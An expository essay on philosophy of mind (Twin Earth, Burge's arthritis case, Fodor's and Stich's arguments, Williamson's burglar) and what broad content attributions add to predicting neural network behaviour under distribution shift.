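# Broad content attributions and predicting AI behavior off the training distribution

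## What do "broad content" and "off the training distribution" mean?

People who work with artificial neural networks often describe the parts of a network by what those parts are about. They say that one unit in an image classifier "detects curves", that another "detects dogs", and that an agent playing a video game "wants the coin". Each description connects something inside the machine to something outside it. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s over whether such connections depend only on what goes on inside a system or also on its surroundings and history. The dispute matters in practice because engineers and safety researchers rely on these descriptions to predict what a system will do in conditions its training did not cover.

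Suppose a company trains a network to sort photographs of farm animals, nearly all taken in daylight. A researcher examines one unit in the middle of the network, a component that produces a single number for each picture. The number is high for almost every picture of a horse and close to zero for cows, sheep and empty fields, so the researcher calls the unit a "horse detector". A farmer later mounts the system on a barn. When a cow walks past at night, the unit's number goes as high as it ever did for a horse.

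The name accurately described the unit's behavior on the training pictures, but anyone using it to predict the response to the cow would have wrongly expected a low number. The researcher can keep the name by insisting that the unit detects horses and made a mistake in the dark, but then the name is no longer a reliable guide to what the unit will do. A colleague might reply that the unit made no mistake, because it had always responded to large four-legged shapes of one even tone. In the training pictures only the horses fitted that description, because the cows were black and white, but at night the cow fitted it too. The researcher and the colleague disagree about what the unit's numbers represent, even though they agree about every number it has produced.

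This case closely resembles what the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a horse that, in poor light, triggers the brain state that dogs normally trigger. They ask what makes that state about dogs at all.

### Vehicle and content

The disagreement over the barn is easier to follow with a distinction that philosophers of mind apply to both brains and maps. The *content* of a state is what it represents. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In the barn example, the vehicle is the activity of one unit, which anyone with access to the network can read as a number. The dispute is over whether its content is *horse* or *even-toned animal shape*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025),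 in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that the two play different roles in an explanation: vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the system's output, while content is the outside condition that makes sense of this activity.

Machine-learning writers tend to use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for the things in the world that those parts represent. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) say that weights connect features, which means features are inside the network, but they also mention "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of a dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things like the color red or a dog's snout, but they also apply it to curve detectors, which are parts of a network.

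Researchers still use "feature" in different senses. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that some layer of the network encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a geometric structure in the space of the network's internal activity. Even researchers who use the internal sense may mean a single neuron, a direction across many neurons, or a node in a larger circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this a terminological ambiguity and traces it to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyze a network.

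The ambiguity matters most when conditions change. "This network has a horse feature" can mean that a certain unit or direction exists, which stays true when the farmer takes the network to the barn because the unit is part of the network. It can also mean that something in the network tracks horses, which might hold for the daylight pictures and fail at night. A reader who confuses the two meanings will assume that the word "horse" stays accurate because the unit still exists. It is safer to use "feature" only for the internal variable and to treat "horse" as a *content label*, the words an observer attaches to that variable.

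None of this explains what would make a content label correct. Landau and Keren observe that machine-learning researchers talk about representation in an operational way, which doesn't require an account of what fixes its content. Philosophers have tried to give one. According to the best-known arguments, facts inside the system are not enough to fix content.

### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

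In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam argued that two traditional assumptions cannot both hold. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Putnam used "psychological state" only for states that don't presuppose the existence of anything besides the person who is in them.

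The argument imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth and even has inhabitants who speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and rain is a compound other than H2O, with a long formula abbreviated as XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water, since it tastes the same and quenches thirst just as well. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same thing there, and would correct themselves once their chemists had analyzed a sample.

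Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when neither planet has the chemistry to tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth matches him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Each of them looks at a lake and says "water". Putnam holds that Oscar's word applies to H2O in 1750, just as it would in 1950, and that his twin's word applies to XYZ. So the two men are in the same psychological state, but their words have different extensions.

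According to Putnam, the extension was settled so early because of how people introduce words of this kind. Someone points at a glass, says "this is water", and means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Whether something is the same liquid depends on its underlying nature, which may take a great deal of science to discover. A speaker can therefore be talking about H2O without being able to tell it from a lookalike.

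The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out a well-known flaw in the story. Human bodies consist largely of water, so Oscar's twin could not be an exact copy of him. Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. In one, he admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. If speakers on Twin Earth used "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms, his molecule-for-molecule double there would mean beech by "elm", even though nothing in the double's head would differ from what is in Putnam's.

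Putnam was writing about words, but Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued for a similar conclusion about thoughts, using an example set on Earth. A patient has many ordinary, true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

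Burge then imagines the same patient in a different linguistic community. The man has the same body, medical history and sensations, and he has heard and spoken the same words at the same times. But doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen there use "arthritis" for a wider family of rheumatoid complaints, including some that occur outside the joints, so the patient uses the word correctly when he speaks to his doctor.

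Burge holds that the second patient has no beliefs about arthritis at all. Nobody around him has a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. His belief is about the wider family of complaints, and it may well be true, whereas the original patient's belief was false. This difference comes entirely from the community. Burge thought the argument would work as well for sofas and contracts as for diseases, so it would apply to nearly all ordinary thought.

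### Broad and narrow content

Philosophers drew two definitions from cases like these. *Broad content* (some authors say "wide") depends partly on the system's environment or history. *Narrow content* depends only on the system's internal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a penny. An exact copy of a penny must have the same shape, but it need not be in the same pocket. Narrow content is like the shape because any exact copy of the thinker must share it.

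*Internal duplicates* are two systems that are alike in every internal respect, even if their surroundings differ. Burge's patient has an internal duplicate in the altered community, and the two differ in broad content. Human duplicates of this kind exist only in thought experiments, but duplicate neural networks are common because anyone can copy a network from one machine to another. A firm that installs the same model at a thousand barns has made a thousand near-duplicates, and any two of them are full duplicates whenever their momentary internal states also match.

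Philosophers have responded to Putnam's and Burge's arguments in three ways. One group, which includes Burge, Robert Stalnaker and Robert A. Wilson, holds that all or nearly all content is broad and doubts that narrow content is very useful.

Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal hold that the examples do not show that any content is broad. Segal points to concepts such as *ghost* and *phlogiston*, which apply to nothing. No real ghost can have helped shape anyone's concept of ghosts, yet people reason with the concept, and it helps explain what they do. These critics say that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has a different concept, which he wrongly attaches to the word "arthritis". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Crane adds that the two patients have all the same dispositions to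 behave, so their thoughts have the same contents. Burge replies that people who half-understand a word still defer to their community's conventions for it, and that others normally take them at their word.

The remaining position is that many states have both kinds of content. Fodor gave an influential argument for it from causal powers in the 1980s. David Chalmers also holds it, and applies it to machines in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He reasons that if Putnam was right about people, then an AI system will represent water only if it has a suitable causal connection to water, and an interpreter will need to know about the system's environment as well as its computations. He thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes, and that an interpreter can often replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose little.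 In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever hold the stronger view that inspecting a network's internal computation will never reveal what its outputs mean, because the facts that determine that meaning lie outside the network.

Putnam's conclusion depends on a judgment about an odd case, and not everyone shares that judgment. When experimental philosophers put such stories to ordinary people, they got varying answers, and some critics complain that Putnam merely stipulated that "water" meant H2O in 1750. These doubts don't affect the definitions, because someone who thinks no content is broad can still understand the claim that some is, and can still ask whether a description that mentions the environment would help predict behavior.

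### Training, weights and activations

Explaining "off the training distribution" requires some background on how a network comes to behave as it does. Cappelen and Dever use an invented example, SmartCredit, which turns a long list of numbers about a loan applicant into a credit score between 1 and 1000. It has ten layers of 128 units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, applies a mathematical function to them and passes the result on. Every connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how much one unit's result counts in the next unit's calculation. A network of this size has about 150,000 connections.

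*Activations* are the numbers that the units produce for a particular input. They differ from applicant to applicant, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. Chalmers compares this to the difference between a person's standing belief that Paris is the capital of France, which persists during sleep, and a judgment the person actively makes at a particular moment. Theståanding belief would correspond to something in a network's weights, and the judgment to something in its activations.

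To train SmartCredit, its programmers collect millions of old cases, each with the score a human assessor gave it. A training program feeds a case to the network and computes the error between the output and the assessor's score. It then works out which small changes to the weights would have reduced the error, makes them, and moves on to the next case. The procedure contains no definition of creditworthiness. With other cases and scores, the same starting network could have ended up sorting people by political affiliation.

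The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the inputs a system was trained on. Statisticians treat the training examples as a sample from it. The distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that input x occurs with correct answer y. Training lowers the average error on the sample, and developers hope this will also lower it over the whole distribution. That hope is reasonable if later inputs come from the same source. In their review of safety methods for autonomous machines, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note that developers often assume they do.

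In the farm example, the training distribution contains many horses in daylight and almost no night scenes, so the picture of the cow at two in the morning is *off-distribution*. The boundary is not sharp, because a network for reading traffic signs may never properly learn a sign that appears in only a few of its training images.

### Two ways for things to change

A *distribution shift* is a change, between training and use, in the inputs or in how they relate to the world. The joint distribution of inputs x and answers y is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. Either factor can change without the other.

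Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Hodge and colleagues give an example close to the barn case, in which developers train a vision model on daytime images and then use it at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a picture of a cow still shows a cow. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify only cartoons.

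In *concept shift*, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer, even though the inputs may look the same as before. The textbook's examples include the names Americans use for soft drinks, which vary by region, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which vary over time. A medical study, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), gives an example that depends less on how words are used. Patients with identical records can fare differently at two hospitals because standards of care differ or because of an unrecorded factor, such as a genetic alteration.

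Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also list *label shift*, in which some answers become more or less common but the mix of inputs that goes with each answer stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Label shift usually changes both the overall mix of inputs and the best guess for a given input, so it combines the two basic changes.

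Seen this way, Burge's thought experiment is a concept shift. The patient has the same pains and says the same words in both communities, but "arthritis in the thigh" is wrong in one and right in the other. Similarly, in Twin Earth, the lake looks the same to Oscar and his twin, and only the liquid differs. The textbook describes an extreme version for machines, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect this change from the inputs alone. A network with fixed weights would keep giving the same outputs for the same pictures, but every output that used to be right would now be wrong.

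The cow at night is a different case because the world's categories hadn't changed, but the network was given a new kind of picture. The activation itself was the surprise. A forecast can therefore be wrong about what a system will output or about whether that output will be correct, and a content label such as "horse detector" encourages people to make both forecasts at once.

Cappelen and Dever discuss a network that has learned to flash a light for photographs of stop signs. They argue that its training record establishes only that the network responds to some structural property, perhaps one that no human language can express, which most of the stop-sign pictures had and most of the others lacked. They note that two networks trained on the same data can sort new cases slightly differently, because training has random elements. The label "stop sign" therefore cannot be an exact guide to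 how both networks sort new cases, even though it fitted both in training.

An observer has a network with fixed weights and a content label for one of its features or goals. On inputs from the training distribution the label fits, meaning that the feature activates, or the agent acts, as one would expect from the label. The network is then used in an environment where the inputs are different or relate differently to the world. What can the observer infer about the network's outputs there, knowing only that the label fit in training, and what else would the observer need to know to infer more?

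## If identical systems compute identically everywhere, what can broad content add to a prediction?

An observer who can read every weight and activation in a network, and who knows every input it will receive, can calculate each output without knowing what any of the units represent. Between 1978 and 1987, the philosophers Stephen Stich and Jerry Fodor reasoned in much the same way about people and concluded that a scientific psychology should do without broad content. They wrote mainly about explaining behavior. The argument needs fewer assumptions when applied to the narrower matter of predicting it.

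### Fodor's formality condition

Fodor's 1980 paper *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*) starts from the idea that thinking is computation. Computation is formal, which means roughly that it responds only to the shapes of the symbols it works on. One can specify a formal operation without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Fodor calls this requirement the *formality condition* and admits that he cannot define "formal" exactly. If the condition holds, two thoughts can affect behavior differently only if their symbols differ in form, so a difference only in what the symbols refer to does not change the process.

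Fodor pictures the mind as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To include the environment, he adds "oracles" that write on the tape as the senses do. The machine's next step depends on what the oracles write, whether or not it is true. If a demon at a typewriter supplied the same symbols, the machine would do the same thing.

Fodor thought that artificial intelligence already worked like this. Terry Winograd had written a program that could arrange blocks on command, report where they were and discuss what it had done with them. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory to hold the data it would have held if they had, so the program ran the same way. Fodor borrowed Putnam's phrase *methodological solipsism* for the policy of studying mental processes without regard to what lies outside the thinker. He meant it as a rule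 for research, and never doubted that the outside world exists or that people think about it.

Fodor gives an example explicitly about prediction, in which John wants to meet the girl next door. If John thinks of her as the girl next door, an observer can guess that he will say so and that he will call on his neighbors. But "John wants to meet the girl next door" would also be true if she lived next door and he believed she was in Latvia. An observer who knows only that the girl he wants to meet lives next door can predict little or nothing about what John will do. Philosophers call a description *opaque* if it reports how the thinker conceives of the object and *transparent* if it reports only which object it is. Fodor argues in his 1980 paper that psychology needs opaque descriptions, because people act according to how they think of the object.

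The example shows that knowing the object of a desire is a poor substitute for knowing how the person thinks of it, but not that the object is irrelevant. If John asks around and people answer him honestly, his search will probably end next door. An observer who knows where the girl lives can expect this, although John can't.

Fodor also had a practical objection. A science of the relations between thoughts and their objects would need to describe each object in the terms used in scientific laws. For salt, that means "NaCl", a description nobody had before chemistry. He concluded that such a psychology would have to wait until the other sciences were more or less finished. This seems less of a worry for someone who only wants a forecast, since a cook can predict that a guest will reach for the salt without knowing what salt is made of.

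### Stich's replicas

Two years before Fodor's paper, Stich (1978) used imaginary replicas of people in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* to argue for a *principle of psychological autonomy*. Under this principle, a theory may use only properties that a person would share with any atom-for-atom replica to explain behavior. These properties depend only on the person's current, internal, physical state, so the principle excludes the person's history and relations to the surroundings, except where these have affected that state.

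Stich supports it with the example of Jones, who writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. Jones may know this, or he may merely believe it because he heard it from someone who was guessing. The difference between knowing and believing lies partly outside Jones, and he writes the same answer either way.

The argument then needs one more premise, that a true belief and a false belief cannot be the same belief. Stich believes that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962. A replica of him made a moment ago would say the same if asked, but its belief is false because it has never tasted any wine. Similarly, if technicians froze Stich, shipped him to Iceland and thawed him out a century or two later in exactly the same state, he would still believe that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby, but both beliefs would now be false. In each case the beliefs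 differ even though the internal states match. By the autonomy principle, then, these beliefs cannot be among the properties that explain behavior.

Stich meant this as an objection to the view that science will explain action by beliefs and desires. He treated the principle itself as obvious. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (1991), he recalls offering little support for it and reports that the published reactions were mostly unfavorable. Some critics denied that psychology has to restrict itself to what replicas share, and others denied that the replicas' beliefs differ in content.

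Neither objection matters much for predicting what the replica will say about the wine. It will give the same answer Stich would give to the same question, whichever theory of belief is correct.

### The argument from causal powers

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor tried to derive the conclusion from how science works in general. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan 1991) and *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation* (Wilson 1992) reconstruct the argument, which in outline goes as follows.

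1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, that is, by the effects they are able to produce.
2. Two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in every situation that the laws of nature allow.
3. A thing's causal powers depend only on its internal physical makeup, which in psychology means the brain.
4. Internal duplicates therefore have the same causal powers.
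5. Internal duplicates can differ in broad content.
6. A scientific psychology should therefore not classify mental states by broad content.

The second premise contains what philosophers call the *cross-context test*. It answers the objection that the twins in Putnam's story do have different effects. When Oscar turns on the tap he gets water, and when his twin does so he gets XYZ. Fodor replies that one has to compare the two men in the same place. Oscar would get XYZ if he stood at his twin's tap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with an astronaut who can lift a hundred kilograms on the Moon. This doesn't make the astronaut stronger than someone who fails to lift the same mass on Earth.

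Fodor compared a psychology based on broad content to classifying every particle in the universe as an "H-particle" when a certain dime of his is heads up and a "T-particle" when it is tails up. He could reclassify every particle by turning over the dime, without affecting any of them. He thought such a psychology would be just as pointless.

Egan agrees that the particle classification is useless, but for a different reason, which is that it explains nothing that ordinary physics leaves unexplained. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by how it formed, and nobody calls geology unscientific for that. On this view, general principles about science can't settle whether broad content is more like the dime or the origin of a rock. The same holds for prediction, since the broad content of a thought may carry information about what is inside the thinker and what it will encounter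 next, whereas the position of the dime carries no such information about a particle.

Wilson objects that the argument uses "causal powers" in two senses. Epidemiologists group viral diseases by their cause, and biologists define species partly by ancestry, so the first premise is true of actual sciences only if "causal powers" includes some facts about history and relationships. But the third premise is true only if the term excludes those facts. This looks like a serious problem for the argument as a claim about science in general. It doesn't affect the claim that duplicates produce the same outputs from the same inputs, because that claim doesn't depend on how sciences classify things.

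One of Wilson's examples has the same structure as the argument about networks. Suppose most victims of the Hiroshima bombing developed a specific cancer. A doctor could then predict the illness from a fact about a patient's past. But the bombing would have caused the cancer by damaging certain cells, and the people with that damage would be the ones who fell ill. A doctor who could examine the cells would learn nothing more about a patient's prospects from knowing whether the patient had been in Hiroshima. Wilson discusses the case because it suits his opponents, who hold that historical classifications are always provisional. He rejects that view as a general account of science, but the example itself is sound.

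### Two networks and a bowl of wax apples

Duplicate neural networks can have separate histories. Suppose two laboratories each train a network to recognize one kind of object. They use the same architecture and the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, so both networks start with the same weights and receive their examples in the same order. Both laboratories use the same photographs of pears as negative examples, labeled 0. For the positive examples, labeled 1, one laboratory photographs apples and the other photographs wax apples. By an enormous coincidence, the two sets of photographs are identical, pixel for pixel.

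The training program receives only the pixels and the marks. At each step it changes the weights by the rule

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), b(t))

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, b(t) for the batch of examples at that step, g for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The two networks have the same weights at the start. If they have the same weights at any step, they also have the same weights at the next one, because the batch is the same and so is the rule. It follows that they have the same weights at the end. (This assumes that both computers carry out every operation in the same order and round the results in the same way.)

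On many externalist theories, the two networks still represent different things. If content depends on the objects that a system's states responded to during learning, one network has an apple detector and the other has a wax-apple detector. When both are shown a wax apple, they produce the same number, but the first network is mistaken and the second is correct. Their outputs will also match on every other picture.

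This case is cleaner than Twin Earth because it doesn't require imagining a second planet or accounting for what the human body is made of. It also differs from copying a trained network to a second machine, because a copy arguably inherits the original's history, while these networks never shared a history.

### Screening off

One can put the point in terms of probability. Let S be the network's complete internal state, including its architecture, its weights and anything held in memory. Let I be the whole stream of inputs that it will receive, O the outputs it will produce, and C its broad content. Then

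P(O | S, I, C) = P(O | S, I)

The equation means that once an observer knows the internal state S and all the inputs I, learning the broad content C does not change the probability of any output O. Statisticians say that S and I *screen off* C from O, as the state of the patient's cells screens off the patient's past from the cancer. If the network is deterministic, each side of the equation is 1 for the output that occurs and 0 for any other. Many language models generate words partly at random, but the equation still holds for them as long as the randomness does not depend on C.

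The formula holds under any theory of content, including theories that make all content broad, because it relies only on how computers work. For the same reason, it doesn't favor narrow content over broad. Narrow content is a function of S, so it also adds nothing for someone who already knows S in full.

How the outputs are described matters. Egan imagines a company that sells two physically identical answering machines, one to a single person and one to the Isle of View Hotel. The first answers a call with "I love you" and the second with "Isle of View". The sounds are the same, so the formula applies to them, but predicting which *message* the caller will hear requires knowing where the machine is. Whether a network's answer is correct, helpful or dangerous likewise depends on the surroundings, and S and I alone may not determine it.

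### What a real predictor does not know

Nobody who predicts the behavior of a large network has all of S and I. When they are unknown, the observer has to average over the possibilities:

P(O | C) = Σ P(O | s, i) · P(s, i | C)

The sum runs over every internal state s the network might be in and every stream of inputs i it might receive. By the screening-off formula, C drops out of the first factor on the right but remains in the second. Broad content can therefore improve a prediction only by changing what the observer should expect about the system's internal state or its future inputs.

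Broad content attributions can carry information about a system's internals. In an invented example, a dealer sells sealed boxes, each with a camera, a small network and a light. Half of the networks are apple detectors and half are pear detectors. When shown ordinary pictures of apples, 95 percent of the apple detectors turn on the light, and so do 5 percent of the pear detectors. A customer who is about to show a box an ordinary picture of an apple should put the chance of a light at 50 percent. If the dealer truthfully adds that the box contains an apple detector, the chance rises to 95 percent, because the customer has learned something about the network's weights. A customer who could open the box and run the network on that picture would not need the label.

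Developers can often inspect their own models' weights and experiment on duplicates, which no psychologist can do with a person. But having the weights is not the same as knowing what the network will do. Running a duplicate on a picture reveals the output for that picture, and the developer still has to guess about untried pictures. People use content labels largely because they want a short description that covers those cases too. But the 95 percent in the example came from ordinary pictures of apples, and it may be of very little use for predicting what the network will do with apples photographed at night.

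Content can also carry information about future inputs. The apple and wax-apple detectors are a useful example because they are internally identical. Each network watches a bowl of apples, real or wax, for a month. Tests on a duplicate have shown that the output drops when fruit wrinkles. Real apples will wrinkle within the month and wax apples won't. The observer has the weights but doesn't know which kind of apple each camera faces. Suppose that nine times out of ten, people install a network among the kind of objects it was trained on. Then the chance of a drop is 90 percent for the apple detector and 10 percent for the wax-apple detector.

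All of that difference comes from the habits of the people who install the networks. If a wholesaler began to ship the networks at random, both figures would go to 50 percent, and the content would no longer help with this prediction. The weights, training histories and contents would all be unchanged, so the observer couldn't detect the change from any of them.

### When the surroundings answer back

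A system that acts on the world affects its later inputs, so duplicates in different surroundings can soon stop being duplicates. This doesn't violate the screening-off formula, because I includes those inputs. But the observer usually has to predict them too.

Sometimes two environments differ in a way that never affects the system. Egan reports an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, in which someone finds a diary with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The reader doesn't know whether the diarist lived on Earth, where the lake contains H2O, or on Twin Earth, where it contains XYZ. The reader can still understand why the diarist stayed out of the water and predict what the diarist will do on the next rough day.

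The same difference decides the outcome in another of Stich's cases. In 1700 an ancestor of his hears from a source he trusts that lizards dissolve in water, and his double on the other planet hears the same story. Lizards do not dissolve in H2O, but some lizards on the other planet dissolve in XYZ. If both men decide to try it, they will make the same movements until the lizard goes into the liquid. Then only the double will see his lizard dissolve, and the two men will presumably say different things. An observer could have predicted this by knowing which liquid each man's word "water" referred to and a little about lizards, but not from knowledge of the two brains alone.

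Fodor revised his argument in 1991, partly because he accepted that some relational properties, such as being a planet, affect causal powers. He proposed that a difference between two causes counts as a difference in causal power only if its connection with the difference in their effects is not a conceptual truth. Thoughts about water lead people to drill for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead people to drill for XYZ. He held that broad content fails the test because this connection follows from how we describe the drilling. A few years later he gave up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology.

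Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, devised a counterexample in which duplicates appear on two quiz shows. English speakers use "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In a second community, the same word covers only jadeite. Each show asks its contestant to identify a piece of nephrite, and both answer "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins and goes home rich, while the other contestant loses and goes back to a dreary job. What a belief is about has no conceptual connection to whether it wins a prize, so broad content seems to pass Fodor's new test.

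Baker's story is partly persuasive as a case of prediction. The contestants make the same sounds until the audience reacts, as the formula requires, and the contents of their beliefs indicate how each audience will react. But an observer could predict the same reactions from the contestants' words and a local dictionary, without attributing any beliefs. Broad content is one convenient way to combine facts about a system with facts about its surroundings, and someone who has those facts separately doesn't need it.

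### Burge's replies

Burge rejected the premise that causal powers must be internal. He granted that causes act locally. An apple can affect what a person does only through light reaching the eye or some other contact with the body. But he denied that we must classify mental states by what is local, and Egan defends him on this point. Fodor had suggested that if twins had different mental states, the environment would have to act on their minds without acting on their brains, which would be mysterious. But Burge's claim is about how we classify mental states, and classifying them by their surroundings doesn't require the environment to influence the mind in any special way.

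This seems right, and it is compatible with the screening-off formula. It removes an objection to broad classification but doesn't show that broad classification helps with prediction. In some sciences it does help. Egan cites Cope's Law, according to which unspecialized species tend to last longer than specialized ones. How specialized a species is depends on its relation to its surroundings, so examining the inside of a single animal would not reveal it. The law is useful for prediction because the surroundings may change, and a specialized species is less likely to survive if they do. Specialization therefore helps predict survival through what will happen to the animals, which corresponds to I in the formula.

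Burge's other reply is to the cross-context test. He argued that we normally judge a thing's powers relative to a normal environment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought it reasonable to distinguish a heart from a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Fodor's test would count the two organs as the same, because each would do the other's job in its place.

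Both ways of classifying the organs help predict what they will do. If each organ stays where it normally is, an observer can reliably predict what a heart will pump from its name, without knowing anything about its valves. After the operation, the waste pump moves blood, so an observer who relied on the names would get both organs wrong. Studying their structure would have let the observer predict both correctly.

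Fodor's test covers what a thing would do in every possible environment, while Burge's standard covers what it does in the usual one. For a trained network, the usual environment is roughly the one that supplied its training distribution, so Burge's standard works best where prediction was already fairly reliable. Suppose a buyer moves the apple-trained network to a shop that sells wax fruit. By Burge's standard, the buyer can say that it is still an apple detector and that the shop is an abnormal environment for it. But to find out what number it will produce there, the buyer has to run it on pictures from the shop or on its twin's old training set.

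## When does saying what a state is about help to predict behavior?

A buyer who can run the network on pictures from the wax-fruit shop can predict its behavior there without knowing what it represents. Most people who make predictions can't run such a test. Someone guessing what a neighbor, a dog or a rival's chess program will do next usually has no duplicate to test and only a vague idea of the inputs to come. Under the screening-off formula, broad content can help such an observer, but the formula does not specify how much or in which cases.

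### Predicting without the mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing will do what its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it works. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires.

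Dennett illustrated how much calculation this saves with a contest between an ordinary person and a Martian who predicts human behavior entirely by physics. Both hear Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is apparently coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The ordinary person predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles.

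The ordinary person's method relies on facts about what the Gardners are thinking of. If Mr. Gardner had a different house in mind, the car would stop somewhere else. The method also works for machines. A chess program may have tens of millions of weights, but someone who has seen none of them can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because the program plays to win and taking the queen usually helps. This prediction requires knowing the program's goal and the position on the board, but not the internal state S.

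Dennett accepted that this shortcut fails when a system doesn't act rationally, and he advised falling back on the design stance or the physical stance in such cases. But it is hard to know when to fall back. Suppose the chess program learned only from games that began in the usual way, and someone sets up a board with five queens on each side. We can still use "it plays to win" to predict its moves as easily as before, but the program may play this position badly, and we couldn't tell that from the description of its goal.

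### The burglar and the diamond

In a 2000 book, Timothy Williamson argued that broad descriptions are especially useful for predicting what someone will do over a longer period. Logins's *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* quotes his best-known example in full. A burglar searches a house all night for a diamond, although every extra hour makes discovery more likely. Williamson says the search lasted so long because the burglar *knew* on entering that there was a diamond in the house.

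A true belief that the house contained a diamond would have been a weaker sign that the burglar would keep searching. Suppose someone had told him that the diamond was under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would have been right that the house contained a diamond, but his belief would have rested on a false premise. After looking under the bed, he would probably have given up and left. A burglar who knows that the house contains a diamond did not base his belief on such a premise, so he is less likely to find something that changes his mind.

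Knowledge is a broad condition even if all content is narrow. Nobody can know something false, so whether someone knows that a house contains a diamond depends partly on the house. Williamson makes a similar point about content. In a simplified version of his example, two travelers are internal duplicates, but one has met tigers in the mountains and the other has met "schmigers", which look just like tigers. Each thinks that the animals he met growl. If tigers growl and schmigers don't, and both men go back to check, the first will probably keep his belief and the second will probably drop it. What each belief is about helps to predict how long it will last, because it indicates which animals the traveler will meet when he returns.

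Williamson measures the value of such predictors with a correlation coefficient. Let c be the probability that the search lasts all night, d the probability that the burglar is in the state used to predict it (knowing, say, or believing truly), and b the probability of both together. The coefficient is then

ρ = (b − cd) / √[c(1 − c) · d(1 − d)]

It is 1 if the state is a perfect guide to the search and 0 if it is no guide at all. Williamson gives a schematic example with three equally likely possibilities, which fits the burglar as follows:

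1. He knows about the diamond and searches all night.
2. He believes truly in the diamond without knowing, and leaves early.
3. He has no true belief about it, and leaves early.

The correlation between knowing and searching all night is 1. For true belief it is (1/3 − 1/3 · 2/3) ÷ 2/9 = 1/2.

Logins also reports an objection by Bernard Molyneux. Suppose another thief removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows there is a diamond in the house, since there isn't one, but he will still search all night. Molyneux adds that an internal duplicate who took the burglar's place on the way would do the same. He concludes that only an internal state is general enough to explain the action. Logins replies that knowledge can account for many long searches without accounting for all of them.

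How much Molyneux's objection matters for prediction depends on how often diamonds go missing. If the missing-diamond case is as common as each of Williamson's three possibilities, the correlation between knowing and searching all night drops from 1 to about 0.58, and the correlation between true belief and searching all night drops to zero. An observer who asked only whether the burglar's belief rested on good evidence would still be right every time. Knowledge predicts the search perfectly only if no burglar has good evidence for a false belief.

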